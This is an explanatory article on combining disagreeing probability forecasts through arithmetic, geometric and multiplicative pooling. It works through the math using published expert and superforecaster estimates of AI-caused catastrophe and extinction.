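# Averaging the probabilities of disagreeing groups: arithmetic and geometric pooling in forecasts of AI catastrophe

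## Who estimates the risk of AI catastrophe, and how far they disagree

Pooling is the combination of several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. Forecasting websites do this daily, as does anyone who reports the average answer to a survey of experts. Pooling has become difficult in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) because people who have thought for years about whether advanced AI could kill most of humanity, or permanently take control from it, give probabilities from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Two common rules are the arithmetic pool, which averages the probabilities, and the geometric pool, which takes the geometric mean of the odds (defined below). The choice hardly matters when the estimates are close together, but for estimates of 1% and 50%, the arithmetic pool is about 26% and the geometric pool is about 9%.

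### What a probability of a one-off event means

We can check a weather forecaster's 20% chances of rain by seeing whether it rains on about a fifth of those days, over many such days. A 20% chance of human extinction this century can't be checked this way because there is only one such century. Forecasters therefore usually read the probability of a one-off event as a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is given what they know. For example, someone whose probability is 20% thinks a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth $20, though for extinction this is only a thought experiment because nobody would be left to collect. Two people can hold different degrees of belief without either having made an arithmetic mistake, since they may have different information or weigh the same information differently.

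That leaves very little to correct a bad estimate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, says there is no objective probability of disaster available but still treats experts' subjective estimates as important inputs to policy.

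The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 20% has log-odds of about −1.39 (using natural logarithms), and 50% has log-odds of zero.

Forecasters like this scale because a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever a person starts. If some news is three times as likely when the event is coming as when it isn't, then by Bayes' rule it triples the odds, for example from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 4, and so adds log 3, about 1.10, to the log-odds. The scale also shows differences that percentages hide. Moving from 0.1% to 1% takes evidence that favours the event by a factor of about ten, whereas moving from 50% to 51% takes almost none.

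### Which event, and by when

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. The most careful definitions come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director defined catastrophic risk as the chance that a given danger kills at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

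Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that any event in recorded history would meet even the definition of a catastrophe. By his figures, the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. The threshold for extinction is even harder to reach, since a nuclear war or a plague would probably spare people in some bunkers and on remote islands.

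Outside tournaments, people more often quote a "p(doom)". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses Wikipedia's loose definition, the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes" from AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean any existential catastrophe or the permanent disempowerment of humanity, in which people may be alive but no longer decide anything important. So a person could consistently give 2% for extinction as the XPT defined it and 30% for doom.

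People often give a p(doom) without a date. Risk accumulates, so a person's probability of catastrophe by 2100 can't be lower than their probability by 2030, and it is usually far higher.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were experts on AI or on other threats to humanity. The other 89 were superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding forecasting record, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Over four stages, participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and revised them.

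The organisers offered prizes for good written arguments as well as for accuracy. They couldn't wait for the answers to questions about 2050 and 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring for those. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned a better score the closer they came.

Rose Hadshar and the institute give these medians in their account of the AI forecasts. "Experts" here means only the AI specialists.

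| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of humanity killed within five years) | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely in a world headed for extinction as in one that is not. The experts' estimates also depended heavily on the date. Their median for 2100 was 150 times their median for 2030.

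Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. When the institute called a few forecasters back in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, they mostly kept their views, according to Astral Codex Ten. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, however, raised their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later.

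Karger and colleagues find the result puzzling if the participants were Bayesian reasoners weighing evidence about a distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. This second explanation fits the finding that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

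Alexander quotes more mundane explanations from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the persuasion over too many questions, 59 in all. He would have preferred to argue about a few central points, such as when AI becomes dangerous if it does not share human goals. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met, though he met only a small fraction of them. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

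A survey after the tournament helps a little to locate the disagreement. The institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that, among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and was still six times as high once both groups assumed AGI. Doubts about whether AGI will come therefore explain only a little of the gap. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a much smaller ratio. This suggests that the groups disagreed more about how quickly AGI would lead to extinction than about whether it ever would. But this is weak evidence at best, because only 23 experts answered and the survey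 did not define extinction.

The superforecasters did better than the experts on reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts. Within both groups, the higher scorers gave lower risks. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best-scoring fifth of experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. But the superforecasters' higher scores may not mean their risk estimates are more accurate, because their lead came from predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

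Outcomes so far haven't settled the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts had nearly identical accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. But across all participants, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

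Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest single share when asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk or assign 100 new researchers.

### Newer estimates

The XPT predates ChatGPT, so its figures are best treated as historical. The largest body of opinion since then comes from AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In 2023, the group asked 1,321 of them a question reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026): how likely did they think it was that advances in AI would one day wipe out humanity, or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way? The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

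This p(doom) question includes disempowerment and has no deadline, so comparing its 5% with the XPT experts' 3% doesn't show that researchers have grown more worried. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that when AI Impacts asked instead about extinction within 100 years, the mean was 14.4%. A mean more than three times the median implies that a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities, and that "what AI researchers think" depends heavily on how their answers are summarised. AI Impacts says in its October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods that it ran the survey again in 2024 and that results are coming soon.

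The most recent expert figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, in which experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe with the same death toll as in the XPT, but under two scenarios. In the first, AI progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the second, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and the median estimates for the same dates were 1%, 5% and 10%.

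Both sets of estimates assume a particular scenario, so turning them into a forecast of what will happen would require each expert to also say how likely each scenario is. Even in the rapid scenario, the 10% for 2100 is no higher than the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming a scenario. The two panels had different members, so the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind, but it gives little sign that AI progress between the two surveys has raised expert medians.

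Specialists in existential risk are harder to summarise, because the figures in circulation are mostly individual ones. The philosopher Toby Ord put existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10% in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, and the researcher Joe Carlsmith arrived at 5% by 2070; Hadshar lists both. The list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes much higher:

- Roman Yampolskiy, 99.9%
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, above 95%
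- Dan Hendrycks, above 80%
- Holden Karnofsky, 50%
- Paul Christiano, 46%

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, is at the other end of the same list, at less than 0.01%. His odds and Yampolskiy's differ by a factor of about ten million. Such lists need to be read with care because they can conflict. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, is at 10–20% in this list and at 50% in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, published the same year.

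Skilled forecasters disagree among themselves as well. Samotsvety (2024), a small forecasting group with a strong record, published six forecasters' probabilities for an AI calamity that might be a precursor to an existential one: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The highest is forty times the lowest, compared with an eightfold gap between the XPT's two medians for extinction by 2100. Samotsvety combined the six probabilities geometrically to get 9.7%, while the arithmetic mean is 17.3%.

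There is a recent probability from the public, but for a much smaller event. In the same 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Members of the public gave a median of 35%, experts 62% and superforecasters 70%. This order is surprising after the XPT, because here the superforecasters are the most pessimistic group. They evidently think AI could cause serious harm, but in 2022 most of them doubted that such harm would reach the scale of the species.

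The public's 35% is for a threshold of 50 people, and a tenth of humanity is about sixteen million times as many, so the figure should not be read as a view on catastrophe. An interested audience does not represent the public either. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this and the researchers' 5% partly to self-selection, since people who go to such an event are likely to be worried already. The public's answers to such questions also shift with the wording.

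### What a single number is for

If informed people put the probability of the same event at 0.4%, 3% and 50%, which probability should a person, or a group whose members disagree, use? Alexander faced this question when the XPT results came out. His private estimate, based on his own judgement, was a 33% chance of extinction from AI, and he lowered it only to 20–25% in response to the results. He also considered generally acting on the experts' view, as a good citizen, while keeping his own estimate unchanged so that other people would not count the same opinions twice.

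In epistemic pooling, people combine probabilities to get a more accurate estimate than their own judgement would give them. In social pooling, they do it to reach a position that people who still disagree can share, whether or not it is more accurate.

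## How the two averages are computed, and when they differ

Epistemic and social pooling can start from the same two formulas, which take a probability and a weight for each person. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and a person with a larger weight has more influence on the result. If there is no reason to favour anyone, each of n people gets a weight of 1/n.

The arithmetic pool multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results:

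arithmetic pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The geometric pool does the same with log-odds:

log-odds of the geometric pool = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

Here ℓ₁ is the log-odds of the first person's probability, and so on. To turn the result into a probability, we undo the logarithm to get the odds and divide the odds by one plus the odds. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the nth root of the product of the n individual odds, which is why the pool is called geometric. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, thinks the log-odds version is perhaps the most natural way to view the rule, because log-odds measure the strength of evidence.

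Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, imagine a meteorologist who must tell the governor of Florida how likely a hurricane is to hit Miami. Three equally trusted weather models give 10%, 25% and 70%. The arithmetic pool is the mean of these, 35%. The geometric pool uses the odds, which are 1/9, 1/3 and 7/3. Their geometric mean is the cube root of 7/81, or about 0.44, which converts to a probability of 0.44/1.44, or about 31%. The two pools differ by only four percentage points, even though the forecasts range from 10% to 70%.

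### Why the geometric mean needs rescaling

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves gives inconsistent results. Suppose two people put the chance of a catastrophe at 90% and 1%. The geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.01), or about 9.5%. They put the chance of no catastrophe at 10% and 99%, and the geometric mean of those is √(0.1 × 0.99), or about 31.5%. The two results should add up to 100%, because one of the two outcomes must happen, but they add up to only 41%. The pooled risk would be 9.5% if we asked about catastrophe and 68.5% if we asked about its absence.

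In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg give the standard fix, which is to divide each geometric mean by the sum of the two so that the results add up to 100%. Here that gives 9.5/41 = 23.2% for catastrophe and 31.5/41 = 76.8% for no catastrophe.

Dividing both figures by the same total leaves their ratio alone. For two people with probabilities p and q, that ratio is

√(pq) / √((1 − p)(1 − q)) = √( p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q) )

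and the right-hand side is the geometric mean of their odds. So for a yes/no question, the rescaled geometric mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds are the same rule.

*Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience* (Allard, Comunian and Renard, 2012) points out that the two averages behave differently when a question has more than two possible answers. Geometric pooling then usually takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so the result depends on how the possibilities are divided into answers. In an example from Neyman, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives the three beds 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. The other looks under the second bed, sees nothing, and gives 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Pooled geometrically over all three beds, the chance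 that the monster is under the third is about 94.6%. But if the question is only whether it is under the third bed, both experts give 49.98%, and the geometric pool is also 49.98%. The arithmetic pool is 49.98% either way, because it uses only the probabilities for the answer in question.

The same thing can happen with AI risk, since the possible outcomes can be split into "extinction or not" or into "extinction, a catastrophe short of extinction, or neither". If each XPT group is treated as one person holding the group's median forecasts for 2100, the geometric pool for extinction is 1.07% with the yes/no split and 1.09% with the three-way split. That difference is too small to matter, but it won't always be. Everything below concerns yes/no questions.

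### Two pairs worked in full

The first pair is the XPT's two medians for extinction by 2100, 3% and 0.38%. With equal weights, the arithmetic pool is (3% + 0.38%)/2 = 1.69%. For the geometric pool, the odds are 0.03/0.97 = 0.0309 and 0.0038/0.9962 = 0.00381. Their product is about 0.000118, and its square root, 0.01086, is the pooled odds. Converting back to a probability gives 0.01086/1.01086 = 1.07%.

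For the hypothetical pair of 90% and 1%, the arithmetic pool is 45.5%. The geometric pool uses the odds, which are 9 and 1/99. Their product is 1/11, and its square root, 0.3015, is the pooled odds. Converting this to a probability gives 0.3015/1.3015, or 23.2%.

The arithmetic pool is 1.6 times the geometric pool for the XPT pair and 2.0 times for the hypothetical pair. The two gaps are much closer as ratios than in percentage points, where the first looks tiny and the second very large.

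Weights can matter as much as the choice of rule. If the person at 90% gets a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the arithmetic pool falls from 45.5% to 23.3%, almost the same as the geometric pool with equal weights. The same change lowers the geometric pool to 5.2%.

The geometric pool is lower than the arithmetic pool in both pairs, but it is not inherently more optimistic. For two equally weighted estimates, it is always at least as far from 50% as the arithmetic pool, on the same side. If the two people had said 99% and 10%, the arithmetic pool would have been 54.5% and the geometric pool 76.8%. The geometric pool is usually the lower of the two in this debate because most published estimates of AI catastrophe are below 50%.

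### How large the gap gets

When probabilities are small, odds and probabilities are nearly the same, and the gap follows a simple rule of thumb. Call the lower estimate p and the higher one rp. The arithmetic pool is p(1 + r)/2. The geometric pool is about √(p × rp), which is p√r. Dividing one by the other removes p:

arithmetic pool / geometric pool ≈ (1 + r) / (2√r)

So the ratio between the two pools depends only on the ratio between the two estimates.

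| Higher estimate divided by lower | Arithmetic pool divided by geometric pool |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 50 |

The choice of rule makes little difference when two estimates differ by a factor of two, but when they differ by a factor of 100, the arithmetic mean is about five times the geometric mean. In the XPT, the two groups' median probabilities of extinction by 2030 were 0.02% and 0.0001%, a ratio of 200. Their arithmetic mean is about 1 in 10,000, and their geometric mean is about 1 in 71,000.

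The rule of thumb is inaccurate when an estimate is large. For 90% and 1%, it gives a ratio of 4.8, but the true ratio is 2.0, because the odds of a 90% event are ten times its probability.

### Zeros, outliers and the median

If one person gives a probability of exactly zero, their odds are zero, and so is the product of everyone's odds. The geometric pool is then zero, no matter how many others disagree or how small that person's weight is. Similarly, a single answer of 100% makes the pool 100%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the formula is undefined, which Allard and colleagues call a deadlock. The arithmetic pool is zero only if everyone with any weight says zero.

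Allard and colleagues suggest limiting the estimates to a range such as 0.1% to 99.9%. That may do little harm in their field, geology. For AI extinction it would overwrite real opinions, since the XPT superforecasters' medians for both 2030 and 2050 are below 0.1%. The result also depends heavily on the lower limit. If one person says 3% and the other says 0%, replacing the zero with 0.1% gives a geometric pool of 0.55%, while replacing it with 0.0001% gives 0.018%. The right replacement is hard to choose because a survey respondent who types "0" may mean 0.4%, one in a billion, or that the question is silly.

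The arithmetic pool has the opposite weakness. The average of n probabilities can't be less than the highest of them divided by n, because the others can't be negative. So if one person in ten says 90%, the arithmetic pool is at least 9%, whatever the other nine say. If those nine all say 0.0001%, the arithmetic pool is still about 9%, while the geometric pool is about 0.0005%, roughly 18,000 times lower. Neither is an obviously sensible summary of the views of nine people who think the event is practically impossible and one who expects it.

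LeCun's figure of below 0.01% and Yampolskiy's 99.9% show the same pattern. If we take LeCun's as exactly 0.01%, the arithmetic pool of the two is 50% and the geometric pool is 24%. But "below 0.01%" could also mean 0.0001%, in which case the arithmetic pool is still 50% and the geometric pool drops to 3%.

The median avoids both problems because it depends on the ranking of the estimates and is unaffected by how far out the extreme ones are. The six Samotsvety estimates, which range from 1% to 40%, show how the two averages and the median change when one person revises their estimate.

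| Estimates | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17.3% | 9.7% | 13% |
| Lowest changed from 1% to 0.01% | 17.2% | 4.8% | 13% |
| Highest changed from 40% to 99% | 27.2% | 19.9% | 13% |

If the most optimistic forecaster lowers their probability of catastrophe a hundredfold, the arithmetic pool barely changes, but the geometric pool halves. If the most pessimistic forecaster becomes nearly certain of catastrophe, both pools rise by about ten percentage points. The median stays at 13% in both cases.

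The drawback of that stability is that when a group has split into two camps, as people have over AI risk, the median mostly reflects which camp is larger. If six people estimate 1% and five estimate 50%, the median is 1%. If one of the six changes their estimate to 50%, the median jumps to 50%, while the arithmetic pool rises from 23% to 28% and the geometric pool from 8% to 11%. With only two estimates, the median also can't settle the choice between the two pools, because the middle of two numbers is their average, and someone still has to decide whether to average probabilities or log-odds.

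### What each rule optimises

Each pool is also the solution to an optimisation problem, and the difference between the two problems explains much of how the pools behave.

A scoring rule grades a probability once the outcome is known. Researchers want proper rules, under which forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they believe. A rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened is not proper. In Neyman's example, a forecaster who believes tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain would expect a score of 0.54 for reporting honestly and 0.70 for claiming to be certain of sun.

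The logarithmic score fixes this by using the natural logarithm of that probability instead. A perfect forecast scores ln 1 = 0, and any other forecast scores below zero. Someone who gave 1% to an event that happens scores −4.6, someone who gave 0.1% scores −6.9, and someone who gave zero scores minus infinity. The units are nats, named after the natural logarithm.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart two probabilities are in these units. The divergence from p to q is

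p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and it is the loss in logarithmic score that a person should expect from reporting q when the right probability is p. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the direction. From 90% to 1% it is 3.82 nats, and from 1% to 90% it is 2.22.

*A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* uses this asymmetry to explain the two rules. The arithmetic pool is the probability that minimises the weighted average divergence from the members to the pool. The geometric pool minimises the weighted average divergence from the pool to the members. For 90% and 1%, the averages in nats are:

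| | Arithmetic pool (45.5%) | Geometric pool (23.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence from members to pool | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Average divergence from pool to members | 1.01 | 0.89 |

To see why the first result holds, suppose one member has exactly the right probability, and each member's weight is the chance of being that member. The overall chance of the event is then the weighted average of the members' probabilities, which is the arithmetic pool. Because the logarithmic score is proper, reporting that chance minimizes the expected loss.

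The second result concerns how wrong the members would be if the pool were right. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the average divergence from any candidate q to the members equals the divergence from q to the geometric pool, plus a constant that doesn't depend on q. The divergence from q to the pool is zero only when q is the geometric pool, so that choice minimizes the average. Neyman and Roughgarden describe the geometric pool as a compromise, because it is the probability that would make the members least wrong on average if it were correct.

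The two directions also explain the behaviour with zeros. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) calls the members-to-pool direction "zero-avoiding" and the pool-to-members direction "zero-forcing". If the pool were zero while some member thought the event possible, the divergence from that member to the pool would be infinite, so the arithmetic pool stays above zero. If the pool were positive while some member said zero, the divergence from the pool to that member would be infinite, so the geometric pool has to be zero too. (Readers who look up these results should check the formulas, because the 2025 paper calls the pool-to-members direction "forward" and the 2026 paper calls it "reverse".)

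These results favour one rule only if there is an independent reason to measure disagreement in one direction. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) counts dependence on direction as a drawback of asymmetric measures, and shows that the arithmetic pool always minimises disagreement for a large family of symmetric ones. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) pairs squared distance with the arithmetic pool and a generalised Kullback-Leibler divergence with the geometric pool, and suggests that philosophers could argue from a measure to a rule or from a rule to a measure. That seems right, so these theorems don't help someone choose a rule if they have no view on how to measure disagreement.

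*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) places both pools in a larger family of rules. Each rule raises the probabilities to a power α, averages them, undoes the power and rescales. Setting α to 1 gives the arithmetic pool, and as α approaches 0 the rule approaches the geometric pool. For 90% and 1%, setting α to ½ gives 39%, and setting it to −1, which amounts to a harmonic mean, gives 9.8%. Koliander and colleagues prove that each rule minimises its own member of a matching family of divergences, so every rule in the family is optimal in this sense.

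### The same gain whatever happens

Let Y be the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for "yes", and N the geometric mean of their probabilities for "no". After the rescaling described above, the geometric pool gives Y/(Y + N) to "yes" and N/(Y + N) to "no".

If the event happens, the pool's logarithmic score is ln Y − ln(Y + N). The members' average score is the average of the logarithms of their probabilities, which is ln Y, so the pool's score is higher by −ln(Y + N). If the event does not happen, the pool scores ln N − ln(Y + N) and the members average ln N, so the pool's score is again higher by −ln(Y + N). This gain is positive unless everyone agrees, because Y + N is below 1 whenever the members' probabilities differ.

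For 90% and 1%, Y + N is 0.41, so the gain is −ln 0.41, or 0.89 nats. This equals the average divergence from the geometric pool to the members.

Neyman and Roughgarden build on this equality. They imagine a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject, hires experts, and pays each one a share of the score that the expert's own forecast would earn. The forecaster then submits a pooled forecast, and the profit is the pool's score minus the experts' weighted average. Under the logarithmic score, the geometric pool guarantees the largest worst-case profit, which is called a max-min result. Its profit is the same whether or not the event happens. A higher probability would reduce the profit if the event doesn't happen, and a lower one would reduce it if the event does, so any change makes the worst case worse.

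Their theorem also covers other proper scoring rules, each with its own pool. Each member's probability gives a difference between the score if the event happens and the score if it doesn't, and the pool is the probability whose difference equals the members' average. Under the logarithmic score, the difference is ln p − ln(1 − p), which is the log-odds, so the pool is geometric. The other common rule, the quadratic or Brier score, penalises the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Its difference is 2p − 1, which is linear in p, so the pool is arithmetic.

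The table shows by how much each pool of 90% and 1% beats the members' average score. The quadratic figures are reductions in the squared penalty, so they can't be compared with the figures in nats.

| Score | Pool | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Arithmetic | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Logarithmic | Geometric | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Quadratic | Arithmetic | 0.20 | 0.20 |
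| Quadratic | Geometric | −0.10 | 0.35 |

Under either scoring rule, the arithmetic pool never scores worse than its members do on average, but the geometric pool's quadratic score is worse than their average if the event happens.

So the max-min argument favours the geometric pool only for someone who prefers the logarithmic score, a preference Neyman and Roughgarden describe as a value judgement. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are very different under the logarithmic score but nearly the same under the quadratic score. There is a good case for using the logarithmic score for extinction, since the whole dispute between the XPT's experts and superforecasters is over probabilities below 5%, where their differences barely affect the quadratic score.

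A guarantee about the worst case doesn't depend on how likely each case is. For the XPT pair of 3% and 0.38%, the geometric pool gains 0.006 nats whether or not extinction happens, while the arithmetic pool gains 0.46 nats if it happens and about 0.0001 if it doesn't. Forecasters should therefore expect a better logarithmic score from the arithmetic pool if they think the true probability is above roughly 1.4%, and from the geometric pool if they think it is lower.

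## Which assumptions make each average correct

Besides optimisation, we can choose a pooling rule by asking how the estimates came to differ. If we can describe the process that produced them, we can calculate the event's probability, and the right rule is the one that gives the same answer. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) do this for about a dozen rules in *Every pooling rule has its world*. Three of their processes matter most for forecasts: one estimate is right but nobody knows which, everyone has the same evidence, or each person has separate evidence.

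### If one estimate is right

In an example from Tammet and colleagues, someone makes a claim about "Cambridge" without saying whether they mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. The claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other. If the speaker is equally likely to mean either, the claim's chance of being true is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. This is the law of total probability, and it is also the arithmetic pool, with weights equal to the chances that the speaker means each city.

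The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose a reader of the XPT results is sure that either the experts or the superforecasters are right about AI risk, and thinks the two are equally likely to be. The reader's probability of extinction from AI by 2100 should then be 1.69%, the arithmetic mean of the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

In this case, a group's weight is the probability that it is right, which is more specific than how much influence it deserves. The argument also assumes that one of the estimates is right. If a reader gives each of the two groups a 40% chance of being right, there is a 20% chance that both are wrong, and the reader needs their own estimate for that case.

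### If everyone has the same evidence

A prior is the probability someone holds before seeing a given body of evidence. If two people have the same prior, see the same evidence and apply Bayes' rule correctly, they end up with the same probability, and the arithmetic and geometric pools both return it. So shared evidence alone gives no reason to prefer one average to the other, and any argument for the geometric pool has to be based on why the estimates differ.

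Tammet and colleagues consider what happens when people exaggerate. Suppose two people start at 50% and have separate evidence, and each reports log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies, so that someone whose evidence supports odds of 4 to 1 reports 16 to 1. Averaging the reported log-odds halves each one and adds them, which gives exactly the right answer. But this works only because the exaggeration factor equals the number of people. Six people would each have to multiply their log-odds by six, and there is no reason to expect that.

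Random error seems a more plausible reason to average log-odds. Suppose everyone reads the same evidence, and each person's log-odds equal the correct value plus a mistake that is as likely to be too high as too low. The mistakes then tend to cancel in the geometric pool. For example, if the correct probability is 1% and two people get the odds wrong by a factor of ten in opposite directions, they report about 0.1% and 9.2%. The geometric pool is 1%, and the arithmetic pool is 4.6%. Forecasters' record on resolved questions can help to show whether their mistakes are symmetrical on this scale.

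### If each person has separate evidence

When people have different evidence, averaging their probabilities loses some of it. Suppose one AI model processes a picture and another processes the accompanying text, and both start from a prior of 50% and assign a claim a probability of 80%. Tammet and colleagues show that the right combined probability is 94%, whereas any average would be 80%. Each model's evidence multiplied the odds by four, so together their evidence multiplies the odds by sixteen.

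For two people with a common prior, the calculation runs as follows. Each person's odds are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of their evidence, meaning how many times likelier that evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. If we multiply the two people's odds together, we include the strength of both pieces of evidence, as we should, but we include the prior odds twice. So we divide by the prior odds once:

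combined odds = (first person's odds × second person's odds) / prior odds

This is the multiplicative pool, which is correct if both people have updated properly from the same prior and their evidence is independent given the outcome. Independence here means that once we know whether the event will happen, knowing one person's evidence doesn't help us predict the other's.

The prior makes an enormous difference. The table shows the multiplicative pool of the XPT's two medians for extinction by 2100, 3% and 0.38%.

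| Common prior | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.012% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 3% | 0.38% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.38% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 10.5% |

With a prior of 1%, the experts' evidence raised the odds and the superforecasters' evidence lowered them, so the two partly cancel and the pooled estimate lies between the groups' estimates. With a prior of 0.1%, both groups found evidence for extinction. The experts' evidence multiplied the odds by 31 and the superforecasters' by 3.8, a combined factor of about 118, so the pooled estimate is 10.5%, well above both groups' estimates. With a prior of 50%, both groups found strong evidence against extinction, and the pooled estimate is far below both of theirs.

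The prior matters even more in larger groups. With n people, the formula divides by the prior odds n − 1 times. For the six Samotsvety forecasters, whose estimates ranged from 1% to 40%, a prior of 10% gives a multiplicative pool of 8.5%, while a prior of 5% gives about 80% and a prior of 20% gives 0.16%. It would be wrong to treat six members of the same forecasting group as six independent sources, but the example shows how much a slightly wrong prior can change the result.

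### If some of the evidence is shared

Most groups share some evidence and hold the rest separately. The formula for the multiplicative pool still works in that case, but with a different denominator. Each person's odds contain the prior, the shared evidence and their own evidence. Multiplying them counts the prior and the shared evidence twice, so we should divide by the odds that the prior and the shared evidence would justify together. The table above therefore also covers this case. If the knowledge that the XPT's two groups shared would justify a probability of 1%, and the rest of their evidence was independent, the correct combined probability is 1.2%.

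We rarely know what probability the shared evidence alone would justify, so people often use a fixed correction called extremising. This moves a pooled probability further from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1. For two people with a prior of 50% and separate evidence, multiplying the log-odds of the geometric pool by 2 gives exactly the multiplicative pool. If they share all their evidence, the right number is 1.

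Tammet and colleagues also simulated an intermediate case, in which the sources shared one observation and each had one of its own. The best fixed correction was to multiply the geometric pool's log-odds by 1.2. This still fell short of the best possible forecast, because the right correction depends on what the shared observation was.

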